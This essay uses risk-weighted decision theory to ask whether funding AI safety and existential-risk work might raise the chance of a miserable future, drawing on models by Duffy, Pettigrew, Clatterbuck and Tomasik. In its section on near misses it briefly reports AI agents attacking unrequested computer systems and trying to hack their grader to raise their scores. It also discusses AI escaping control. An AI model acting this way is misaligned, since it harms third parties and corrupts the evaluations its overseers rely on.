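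Pettigrew had already answered that any plausible rule for pursuing total welfare will sometimes override a unanimous preference. Mogensen accepts this but asks what reason then remains for consulting people's attitudes to risk. If the point was to respect how they would choose for themselves, the donor should work out each person's risk-weighted prospects and then combine them. A utilitarian can't do this, because it sometimes means preferring an option that is certain to turn out worse. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replied that the donor has to justify to the people affected only her choice of risk function, not the decision she reaches with it, because morality fixes the values and evidence fixes the probabilities, leaving only the attitude to risk open. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy people whose shared preference the donor had overruled.

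Combining individual prospects has a worse problem when the choice affects who will exist. A person's prospects under a gamble depend on how well off she is in every outcome, but she may not exist in some of them. Mogensen considers three solutions. The donor could count only people who are certain to exist, but that excludes almost everyone in the far future. She could assign zero welfare to non-existence, which Mogensen finds as hard to believe as assigning a temperature to logic. Or she could first value each possible population by its members' prospects given that it exists, and then apply REU across the populations.

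Mogensen tests the third method on a gamble with three equally likely outcomes. One outcome contains two people, and the gamble is worth 6.67. Adding a third person whose life is worth living to that outcome, while changing nothing else, lowers the gamble's value to 4.56. This happens because the outcome now has the same population as another, so the method merges the two and counts the uncertainty between them twice. Mogensen claims that no known principle both respects people's attitudes and gives acceptable results when populations vary, but does not claim to have ruled out every possible principle.

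Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the donor must defer to future people's attitudes to risk at all. They explain the climbers' case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

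Their main objection is that today's choices help determine future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child ten years later who is sure of a satisfied one. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up fond of risk. If she has the first child, that child's attitude implies she should have declined the gamble, and if she has the second, that child's attitude implies she should have taken it. Judging each option by the attitudes it would create avoids this contradiction but leads to another odd result, since a parent would then have a reason to raise a child somewhere slightly worse because children there learn to like risk.

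Pettigrew's fallback is to be cautious if every population that might exist would be cautious on the whole. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that condition is unlikely to hold, and that the same puzzles return if the populations are cautious to different degrees. These points and Mogensen's objection seriously weaken the universal version of the argument. The first version still applies to a donor who is herself risk-averse, even if she accepts all of these objections.

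### Improving the future instead of ending it

For a risk-averse person, another point made by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh matters more. Someone whose overriding aim is to avoid a long miserable future can work on that directly, for example by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, moving the probability to mediocre and flourishing futures first-order dominates moving it to extinction, so it is better at every level of risk aversion.

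Ending humanity might still be the cheaper way to reduce misery by a given amount, since threats such as totalitarianism can return for as long as people exist. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that the Quiet End Foundation has no real-world counterpart. A voluntary end would require everyone to stop having children. The other routes they consider involve disasters such as war or severe climate change. If these failed to end humanity, they would make life worse for the survivors and so raise the chance of the outcome the donor fears.

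Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that REU can count against preserving humanity so that it can prevent harm elsewhere. Imagine two planets that share one fate, with a 70 percent chance of utopia (worth 100 for each planet) and a 30 percent chance of dystopia (−100). With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −2 for one planet, so a donor would rather have the planet empty. If humanity ends now, the other planet still faces the gamble, and the total is −2. If humanity waits, there is an even chance that it will learn to prevent civilisation on the other planet too, after which it ends both. Waiting might stop a gamble the donor considers unacceptable, yet its value is −15.5. It halves the chances of both utopia and dystopia, but REU cuts the weight on utopia to a quarter and the weight on dystopia only to a little over half. An evaluator who only wanted less suffering would wait. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh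 leave open whether this is a reason to give up REU.

In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson argues that longtermists should evaluate a policy alongside the other risks that society will face. A planner who does this should accept some policies that would look too risky alone. The reasoning seems to suit policies whose good and bad outcomes can even out over many decisions. It helps less with survival, where one outcome may determine the value of everything that follows.

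The direct approach also shows that the Happy Future Fund needs only a small repair. In Pettigrew's model, the Fund raises the probability of misery by about one in a trillion. If it spent enough of its money on preventing misery to cancel that increase, and still lowered the probability of extinction, it would first-order dominate doing nothing. The Quiet End Foundation could do the same, as Pettigrew points out, and a sufficiently cautious donor might still prefer it to the Fund. But a funder deciding whether to support survival work at all is usually comparing it with doing nothing, and cancelling the added risk of misery is enough for that comparison.

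## What have models found when they compare risky and cautious projects?

Someone repairing the Happy Future Fund would need to know its effect on the chance of misery to within about one in a trillion. But real funders are often unsure whether a project will change anything, or whether any change will be for the better. Laura Duffy's 2023 model for Rethink Priorities accounts for this kind of uncertainty. It uses several decision rules to compare projects that reduce existential risk (extinction, or another catastrophe that destroys most of the future's value) with work on global health and farm animals.

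### Duffy's two projects

The existential-risk projects in the model are hypothetical types rather than real charities. The risky project is less likely than the conservative one to change the level of risk, and any change it makes is more likely to be harmful, but its average benefit is larger. Duffy models each project twice, once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

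Each score is an exponent of ten. Under risk-neutral evaluation, a score of 5.0 means $1,000 buys about 100,000 years of healthy human life. Bed nets against malaria score 1.3, or about 20 years. A minus sign means the project is worse than doing nothing, so −5.3 is a loss of about 200,000 units. These are the scores for the long-lasting versions.

| Rule | What gets extra weight | Risky project | Conservative project |
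|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Nothing | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| REU, moderate | The worst states of the world | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| REU, moderate, with strong ambiguity aversion | The worst states, and the lowest estimates | −4.2 | 3.6 |
| Expected difference, milder ambiguity aversion | The lowest estimates of how much the project reduces risk | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Expected difference, stronger ambiguity aversion | The same | −5.1 | 4.4 |
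| Difference-making REU, moderate | Cases where the project does harm or nothing | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Weighted linear utility, moderate | Harm the project does, in proportion to its size | −5.4 | −3.8 |

The REU rows apply Buchak's rule to eight states of the world, which combine three possible evils: hens suffering immensely, farmed shrimp suffering immensely, and an existential catastrophe. The last two rows measure only what the project changes, and count a benefit only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The expected-difference rows are more favorable to projects because they count a lower probability of catastrophe as a benefit in itself. Nobody knows how much a given project lowers that probability, so Duffy produces many estimates and gives extra weight to the worst of them.

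Scores in different rows can be in different units, so it is safest to compare the two projects within a row. The risky project is about 2.5 times as good as the conservative one under both risk-neutral evaluation and moderate REU, so aversion to the worst outcomes gives no reason here to prefer the conservative project. The milder form of ambiguity aversion, however, puts the conservative project ahead by a factor of about eight, and the stronger form makes the risky project worse than doing nothing, while the conservative one loses little. The shorter-lived versions have much lower scores but the same signs.

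The expected-difference scores apply to a funder who dislikes ambiguity about her own contribution. A funder who dislikes ambiguity about how the world will turn out may not object to the risky project. Greaves and colleagues note that the overall risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and that there is no particular reason to expect a project that reduces that risk to add to the ambiguity.

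### Why difference-making aversion rejects both projects

A little difference-making risk aversion is enough to reject every existential-risk project Duffy modelled. Suppose a donor must either save 10 people for certain or take a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral donor takes the chance if it is above 1 percent. A donor who requires at least 3 percent would fund none of the projects under difference-making REU. With the risk function p^k, her k is about 1.31. With the same k, Pettigrew's birdwatcher would still want about 40 species for certain before she gave up an even chance of 100.

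A simplified project shows why. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, a smaller chance of causing an equally bad one, and otherwise does nothing. At k = 1.31, the rule shrinks the chance of success to about 1 in 76 million and multiplies the chance of backfire by about 1.3. The project is then better than doing nothing only if success is at least about 100 times as likely as backfire. A donor who requires a 5 percent chance before choosing the 1,000 people over the 10 has a k of about 1.54, which raises the required ratio to about 2,600.

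If a project cannot backfire, its value under this rule stays above zero however unlikely it is to work. A high chance of achieving nothing can therefore make a grant unattractive, but not worse than keeping the money. When a project can backfire, better odds of success help a great deal. If the chance of averting the catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, the donor with k = 1.31 would need success to be only about 11 times as likely as backfire.

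### What the model leaves out

The model's eight states do not include a long, miserable future. Catastrophe is the model's worst outcome for humanity, so preventing it always counts as what Buchak calls insurance, and Pettigrew's problem cannot arise. A project that saved humanity for a miserable future would score as a success. The conservative project's 3.6 is therefore evidence that it withstands doubts about whether it works, but the figure does not account for how good or bad the survivors' future would be. Duffy lists future suffering risks as a possible addition to a later version and warns that many of the inputs are guesses.

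The scores also don't show the boost that risk aversion should give to insurance, which it made look better than a steady programme in Buchak's example. The long-lasting risky project is about 5,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets under risk-neutral evaluation, but only about 1,000 times as cost-effective under moderate REU. This may be because catastrophe is common in Duffy's simulations. With r(p) = p², a cut in the chance of the worst outcome gains weight only if the chance of avoiding that outcome is above one half, so it loses weight when catastrophe is more likely than not.

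### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among existing charitable funds, using a new model to set the shares. The model replaces Duffy's invented projects with real funds, including one for AI. It estimates each fund's effects in six periods, the last beginning 500 years from now, under eight attitudes to risk. It then scores the funds under 14 worldviews, or sets of moral and empirical assumptions.

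One of the eight attitudes discounts the most optimistic results. It gives full weight to simulated outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, after which the weight falls to 1 percent at the 99th and zero by the 99.9th. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies this attitude to a worldview that values only humans and counts effects more than 500 years away at a tenth of their size.

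| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

All three catastrophe funds go from a gain to a loss under the discounting, but the AI fund changes most. The biosecurity fund's loss is about a twentieth of its risk-neutral gain, while the AI fund's loss is about 25 times its gain. The figures imply that the discounting removes an expected benefit of roughly 2.8 × 10^31 from the top of the AI fund's distribution, and that the remaining outcomes average a harm nearly as large. The fund's positive risk-neutral score is therefore a small difference between two huge numbers, and a modest change to either could make it negative.

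Rethink Priorities presents the discount as distrust of extreme simulations, but it has the same form as REU. It weights each outcome by its rank, and better outcomes never get more weight than worse ones. Because the discount applies to the difference the fund makes, it is also a kind of difference-making risk aversion. Someone who rejects that attitude needs another reason to accept the negative scores. Distrust of the simulations could be one, if the highest results come from mistakes in the model rather than real but unlikely successes.

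Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* calls the 97.5th-percentile cut-off a judgement call and says that a different cut-off would have given different results. A worldview in the model can also exclude any period in which a best guess about whether the effects are good or bad would be arbitrary. Excluding everything after 500 years removes most of the expected benefit of preventing extinction and most of the expected harm of causing it. Rethink Priorities concludes in its *Frequently asked questions* that approaches to risk matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness in deciding where to give.

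The model assumes that each extra dollar does less good as a fund grows, but it does not separate a falling chance of success from a rising chance of backfire. This is its most important gap for a risk-averse funder. A risk-neutral evaluator can treat the two alike if they lower the average by the same amount, but an evaluator averse to difference-making risk cannot, as the simplified project shows. The model also treats AI work as a single entry, so a funder cannot use the AI fund's score to judge whether auditing, control or cooperation research is safer to fund.

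### Which AI work looks safest?

Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk based on Duffy's work and related models, goes further by ranking kinds of AI work. The talk starts with how much it matters that a project might backfire. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20 percent chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55 percent chance of being good. If harmful effects were as large as good ones, the average reduction in risk would be only 2 percent of what a success achieves, though Duffy assumes that harmful effects are smaller. Projects that reduce risk a great deal when they succeed can still be worthwhile at these odds, but for projects with more realistic effects, the chance and size of a backfire become extremely important.

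Clatterbuck looks for projects that suit all three kinds of risk aversion because they are unlikely to make things worse, likely to make some difference, and predictable. In biosecurity, protective equipment and air filtration do well. They are useful even if no extreme pandemic comes, and it is hard to see how they could cause one. Technology for deploying new vaccines quickly falls in the middle, because it might also make viruses easier to engineer. Searching for dangerous viruses, or creating them for study, does worst.

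For AI, Clatterbuck puts governance and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) in the safest group. A pause in AI development comes next, since it might let less scrupulous developers get ahead. Designing and deploying new agentic capabilities, which let AI systems act on their own, comes last despite a potentially high expected value. Clatterbuck says this part of the talk is speculative and that the team had not investigated it.

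The placement of governance is the hardest to defend. In the same talk, Clatterbuck says that an action's effects are harder to predict when it changes underlying causal structures or people respond to it in complicated ways, and gives the example of a law against nuclear war that makes war more likely. AI governance tries to change how companies and governments behave, so by this standard it should be among the more ambiguous options. Evaluations fit the safest group better, at least until someone changes a major decision because of them.

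Clatterbuck also points out that some outcomes may be worse than extinction, such as an AI dictatorship under which people are miserable, or the mistreatment of huge numbers of digital minds. In a model by Arvo Muñoz Morán, described in the talk, a future in which risk falls after a dangerous period and value grows with the cube of time is worth about 110 million times as much as one in which risk and yearly value stay constant. Clatterbuck concludes that how humanity survives may matter more than whether it does. The model doesn't include negative futures, but this conclusion would apply to them too.

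### Should a funder care about making a difference herself?

The conservative project passes every test in Duffy's table except the two for difference-making aversion, so it matters whether that attitude deserves any weight.

Greaves and colleagues' main example against difference-making aversion is the coin example, which they call "Swap and sweeten". In it, a donor picks option A, which is certain to add 10, although option B is better for the world. Two steps turn A into B. The first swaps A's results on heads and tails, which leaves the world's prospects unchanged because the coin is fair. The second sweetens the result on tails, which improves those prospects. A person with difference-making aversion objects to the swap, because an action that always added 10 now adds nothing on heads and 20 on tails.

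The same attitude can be self-defeating when several people share it. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does harm equal to 0.9 of a life. A risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If r(p) = p² applies to the difference each person makes, a risky project is worth 1 and a safe one 1.1, so both choose the safe project and together achieve the equivalent of 2.2 lives saved. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain. Grant-makers who fund different approaches to the same problem could easily face this situation if one approach is likely to work where another fails.

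Ambiguity aversion about one's own contribution leads to a similar loss. Suppose two people bet on opposite colours, and each can use an urn with a known mix of balls or one with an unknown mix. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. If both bet on the same ball from the unknown urn, exactly one of them must win, so the larger number of lives is certain to be saved. Each may still choose the known urn to avoid ambiguity about their own bet. Unlike difference-making risk aversion, this attitude need not violate stochastic dominance, so it is somewhat easier to defend.

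Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, has some sympathy for the idea but objects to the usual version, which compares every action with doing nothing. Almost any action changes who suffers from distant accidents. Suppose doing nothing leads to a tornado in one state of the world, and acting leads to an equally bad one in another, equally likely state. The chance of a tornado is the same either way, yet with r(p) = p² the action counts as a loss of half a tornado. Every project has side effects like this, so the rule could almost always recommend doing nothing.

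It can also discourage safer projects. Suppose a large foundation plans to fund Duffy's risky project, and an adviser could persuade it to fund the conservative one instead. If the adviser takes the foundation's plan as her baseline, every case in which the risky project would have succeeded counts as harm done by her advice. Her caution then gives her a reason not to try to change the plan.

Clatterbuck has offered two kinds of defence, one of them practical. A donor can make an educated guess at what her gift adds but has no idea how much value the world contains, so focusing on her own contribution may be a sensible way to do good with limited knowledge. Parents who look after their own children may likewise do more good than they would by caring equally for everyone's. But how much risk is sensible also depends on the rest of the world. Someone who needs $1,000 by tomorrow to avoid a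 beating should play safe if she has $950 and take a long shot if she has $100. If she follows a rule that ignores what she already has, she will treat both cases the same way. Clatterbuck suggests focusing on one's own contribution only where doing so doesn't violate dominance, and doubts that it often serves the overall good.

The other defence is that making a difference matters in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who feel this way want a more meaningful life, which is different from wanting a better world. Clatterbuck replies that the feeling persists when someone else acts. Many people would object if a philanthropist moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects that she thought had a 1 percent chance of being sentient, and their objection has nothing to do with their own lives. People also blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one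 who was equally reckless but got home safely, which suggests that they care about what an action actually causes. These examples show that the intuition is common and not merely selfish. They don't rebut "Swap and sweeten", because someone who accepts them must still agree that a worse prospect for the world is sometimes the right choice. By early 2024 Clatterbuck was less drawn to difference-making aversion, and more averse to ambiguity, after seeing how much the value of existential-risk work depends on whether a tiny probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

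For a funder who wants the world to go well, the conservative project's −3.8 is a weak reason to reject it. The drop in the risky project's score under ambiguity aversion deserves more attention because it reflects real doubt about whether the project helps or harms.

A funder who still cares about her own contribution could adopt one of the repairs that St. Jules proposes. One gives less than proportional weight to large gains and large losses alike. For example, a project might have a two-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance of causing an equally bad one. The usual rule rejects this project at k = 1.31, but the symmetrical rule ranks it above doing nothing because it is more likely to succeed than to backfire. The symmetrical rule also shrinks the value of averting a catastrophe, so the project might still rank below bed nets.

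Comparing each option with every other, with no single baseline, can instead favour long shots even more than expected value does. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Compared with the long shot, choosing the certain life risks giving up nearly a million others, and a cautious person may find that loss more alarming than the long shot's high chance of saving no one. Under this method, adding a third option can also change which of the first two ranks higher.

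St. Jules's third repair orders each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them, so the worst case with the project is compared with the worst case without it. The tornadoes then cancel out, and B beats A in "Swap and sweeten". The project that averts two catastrophes for every one it causes shows only a gain, because only the lower overall chance of catastrophe counts. But the "difference" no longer describes what the project changes in any particular state of the world, which was much of the original appeal.

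Project A, the survival project that raised the chance of a long miserable future from 5 to 6 percent, still has a negative value under this version. After sorting, it has a 1 percent chance of losing 100, a 4 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 2 percent chance of gaining 90. With r(p) = p², its value is about −1.9, even though the expected gain is 1.2.

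## Which AI safety projects make both survival and a terrible future more likely?

Project A is invented, and a funder might doubt that any real AI safety work has similar effects. Much of that work is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) calls alignment research robustly positive, meaning very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios, because it lowers existential risk and is unlikely to backfire.

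McAleese doesn't say how unlikely. His definition also counts scenarios without weighting them by how bad they are, so a project that helps in 99 scenarios out of 100 qualifies even if the hundredth is the worst of all. How rare the bad cases must be depends on the funder. Suppose a small project reduces the probability of extinction and shifts some of that probability to the long miserable future. The rest goes to the mediocre and flourishing futures in proportion to their starting chances. With the starting chances and values from Project A's table, the project beats doing nothing if the miserable future's share of the shifted probability stays below these limits.

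| Funder's k | Largest share that may go to misery |
|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 33% |
| 1.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 8% |

If at most one in twelve of the worlds that alignment research saved turned out miserable, McAleese's claim would hold for every funder with a k up to 3. A fifth of the worlds that Project A saves turn out miserable, which is too many for a funder with a k of 2. These limits depend on invented figures, but they show roughly how large a backfire has to be to matter.

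### Systems that almost share human values

Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that nearly succeeding at alignment could be worse than failing completely. An AI system whose only goal is making paperclips has no reason to create minds. A system with roughly human values might create a great many, and a small mistake about what is good for them could make their lives terrible. Tomasik calls this a near miss. Of the four futures, alignment research makes extinction less likely. Most of that probability shifts to the mediocre and flourishing futures, but some shifts to misery because of near misses.

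In one of Tomasik's examples, people ask a system to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates enormous numbers of creatures with severe mental illness. In a more extreme example, the system represents human values perfectly, but an error flips a sign, so it minimises what it should maximise. A more accurate representation then makes the result worse. Tomasik hopes that this case is unrealistic, and he notes that error-correcting memory, sanity checks and independent teams could all guard against it. People do make such mistakes, though. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a phishing email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the attackers got into the account, whereas a typo that produced gibberish would have done no harm.

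Near-miss risk rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. It is close to zero with no research, because nobody has pointed the system towards human values, and zero with perfect research. Nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on, so it is unclear whether one more grant would raise or lower the risk.

The argument is strongest for people who care only about reducing suffering. Tomasik supposes that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. A system that opposes suffering can remove only that millionth, but if its goal were reversed, it could create all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, giving the system that goal does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether it holds. Someone who gives happiness as much weight as it has in Pettigrew's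 model also has a flourishing future to gain, so the much looser limits in the table apply to her.

Tomasik also gives one of the better replies, which is that his curve covers only suffering from near misses. A system indifferent to people might run simulations of humans or animals in agony because they were useful for some task, and nothing in its goals would stop it. A system with nearly human values might at least rule out the worst torture. If so, some of the probability assigned to extinction in the four futures should be assigned to misery instead, and alignment research reduces that risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, likewise argue that a superintelligent system could either cause or prevent suffering on a vast scale.

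Another reply is that failed alignment rarely leaves anyone alive to suffer. Suppose alignment has an even chance of success. If 2 percent of failures leave people alive, failures make up about 2 percent of the worlds in which people survive, well below every limit in the table. If 20 percent of failures leave people alive, that share rises to about 17 percent, which is slightly too high for a funder with a k of 2 if all those worlds are miserable. I expect the main dispute to be over how many failures leave people alive. Someone worried about near misses will say that partial success keeps people alive, so the number should rise as research improves. And the badly made minds in Tomasik's first example could suffer whether or not any humans survived.

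Researchers could study this by training models on goals with small deliberate errors and seeing whether the models end up indifferent to what people wanted, harmlessly odd, or opposed to it. The best-known failure so far looks like indifference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them, all to get a better score. One incident involving systems of limited ability is weak evidence about where the peak is, but it doesn't support the sign-flip story.

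A funder can act without settling this question. Tobias Baumann, whose criticisms influenced Tomasik's essay, proposes in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* that some researchers should work directly on preventing particularly bad outcomes, instead of treating alignment with human values as the only goal. Tomasik agrees that research on avoiding near misses probably does more good than increasing or decreasing funding for alignment research in general. One idea is to design systems so that a small error can't turn a good goal into the worst possible one. Adding enough of this work to an alignment grant would be the same kind of fix as the one for the Happy Future Fund.

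### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

Alignment could also succeed completely and still lead to a miserable future if the people the system obeys are cruel or indifferent. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or desert. AI systems that did those jobs without refusing would remove this check, and a small group might then hold power for as long as the systems kept running. Alignment research would make extinction less likely, because obedient systems don't seize control for themselves, but it would also make the kind of oligarchy Pettigrew imagines more likely.

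A future can go wrong in this way even without a tyrant. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in its moral mistakes. Factory farming is an obvious candidate for such a mistake. Spreading control among many people protects against a cruel ruler, but it doesn't prevent cruelty that nearly all of them accept.

Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall, because a system that is easier to control is easier for malicious people to use. His main example is language agents, which use a language model to plan and act. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that misuse is a serious danger and that there may be hard trade-offs, but he makes two objections. First, Yum weighs benefits such as cancer detection against harms such as surveillance, but the comparison should include only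 what alignment changes, and most of these effects will come with better AI whether or not anyone solves alignment. Second, Yum leaves out the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent, in which an AI system escapes human control. Yum suggests that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, such as when a translation program garbles a name, but Kirk-Giannini replies that the worry is about highly capable systems that competently pursue unintended goals.

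Both points seem right to me about average outcomes. But Kirk-Giannini judges an alignment strategy by whether it makes a safe outcome more likely, without distinguishing among unsafe outcomes. Suppose alignment research lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by one. A safe outcome becomes four points more likely, so the research passes this test. If the tyranny is as bad as Pettigrew's miserable future, the research is roughly Project A, and a fairly cautious funder would reject it.

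The result therefore depends heavily on how bad the tyranny would be. Project A's table puts misery at −100, but a lasting dictatorship might be worth, say, −20 if most people's lives were bad without being constant agony. A funder with a k of 2 could then accept dictatorship in almost half of the saved worlds, compared with 16 percent at −100. If most people led tolerable lives, the outcome would count as mediocre, and the problem would largely disappear for anyone who cares only about welfare.

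In a public argument about control in November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer warned against handing society over to AI, and Anthropic's Amodei denied wanting people to give up their free will to it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. That leaves open which people should be in charge. Useful evidence would include who inside a company can change a model's instructions or retrain it, whether they could do so secretly, and whether the model refuses illegal orders from its own developers. The comparison also needs a baseline, because if powerful systems would obey someone even without the grant, the grant adds little to the danger, and a grant that spreads control more widely would reduce it.

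### Safety work that speeds up AI

Methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it more useful, so companies can earn more from it and build the next one sooner. Concern for safety can also lead a company to race, if it thinks its rivals are careless and the world is better off when it gets to each stage first.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the main example. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI progress. They say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that it has weakened its safety pledges while using its reputation to attract investors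 and staff. The Center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* goes further, claiming that Anthropic has pushed recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, more aggressively than any other company.

There is good evidence that Claude speeds up Anthropic's work. The company told investors that each new Claude directly speeds up development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. According to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, the evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the past, mainly because of AI tools. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell short.

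Amodei's defence is what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that publishing safety methods lets rivals adopt them and that good practices attract staff, which pushes other companies to match them. When new employees join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example draws others into both races, that its best practices are still badly inadequate, and that it could set an example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes.

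Amodei and the critics disagree about facts. If Amodei is right, the strategy makes extinction less likely and better futures more likely. If the critics are right, it does the reverse. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, so extinction becomes more likely, and so does misery if hurried companies settle for near misses or one company ends up with most of the power. Doing nothing then first-order dominates the strategy, so it is the better choice whatever the evaluator's attitude to risk.

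McAleese's model gives a rough estimate of how much risk is added by building superintelligence sooner. He guesses that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. On those figures, a company that brings superintelligence forward by six months must lower the risk by half a percentage point in other ways to offset the lost research time. The guesses are old and very uncertain. Amodei now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn so much from current models. If he is right, losing time adds far more risk than McAleese assumed, and the race to the top must reduce risk by more to compensate.

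The race to the top has had at least one visible success. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, OpenAI made a similar promise, although Mowshowitz says that neither company has fully delivered that access. Nobody has measured how much sooner the whole field will reach dangerous capabilities because Anthropic is in it. METR's finding covers only Anthropic's own speed, and rivals might have moved just as fast without Anthropic. Comparing how rivals' spending and release dates changed after each of Anthropic's advances would help estimate its effect.

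A funder of an outside research group has the narrower question of whether companies could use the results to build stronger models sooner. She should also be careful whom she asks. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic's leaders are close to being the AI safety field's only funders, and that this discourages researchers from criticising the company. If that is even partly true, a lack of complaints from the field is weak evidence that the strategy works.

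### Slowing down and losing the lead

A slowdown that every developer joined would give safety research more time. It would make extinction less likely, and a future of misery less likely too if rushed work is a cause of near misses. A slowdown that only careful developers joined could have the opposite effect by letting careless or authoritarian developers take the lead. Clatterbuck gives a pause a middling rating because of this worry.

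In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, though not about stopping. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and after the OpenAI incident he feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. His November essay proposes a law requiring companies with the most advanced models to accept risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also bar a much more capable model from helping to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could also block models whose capabilities had passed set thresholds without matching gains in safety, but that the essay doesn't specify those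 thresholds.

A slowdown is riskier when careful developers have a smaller lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead over China if it delayed the next model by the full period. The actual delay should be shorter, since work with older models could continue. Followers that copy the leader would also slow down. Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips and data centres available to China, to make waiting less risky. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the objection about China is manageable. He asks Amodei whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

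Other critics think Amodei asks for too little or too much. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the congressman Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would shut out new companies and protect Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, accepts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that it gives some group collective power over the path of AI. These objections describe another route to concentrated power, but a market with three protected companies is far from a miserable future lasting a billion years. For the four futures, I think the more serious question is whether a government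 that wanted AI for its own ends could take control of an agency with these powers.

A delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that a well-aligned superintelligence might remove. McAleese finds the added risk small for ongoing dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids, at about 0.003 percentage points a year, against the one point a year gained from alignment research. New technologies such as engineered pathogens worry him more. He puts their combined risk at about 8 percent this century, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. A delay would still be worthwhile at that rate, but the risk may not be spread evenly. He also warns that computer chips keep getting cheaper during a pause, so more groups could afford to build a dangerous system when it ends. For these reasons he leaves slowing AI off his list of robustly positive actions. His model also treats every existential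 catastrophe alike, so it can't show whether a delay would replace some extinctions with something worse.

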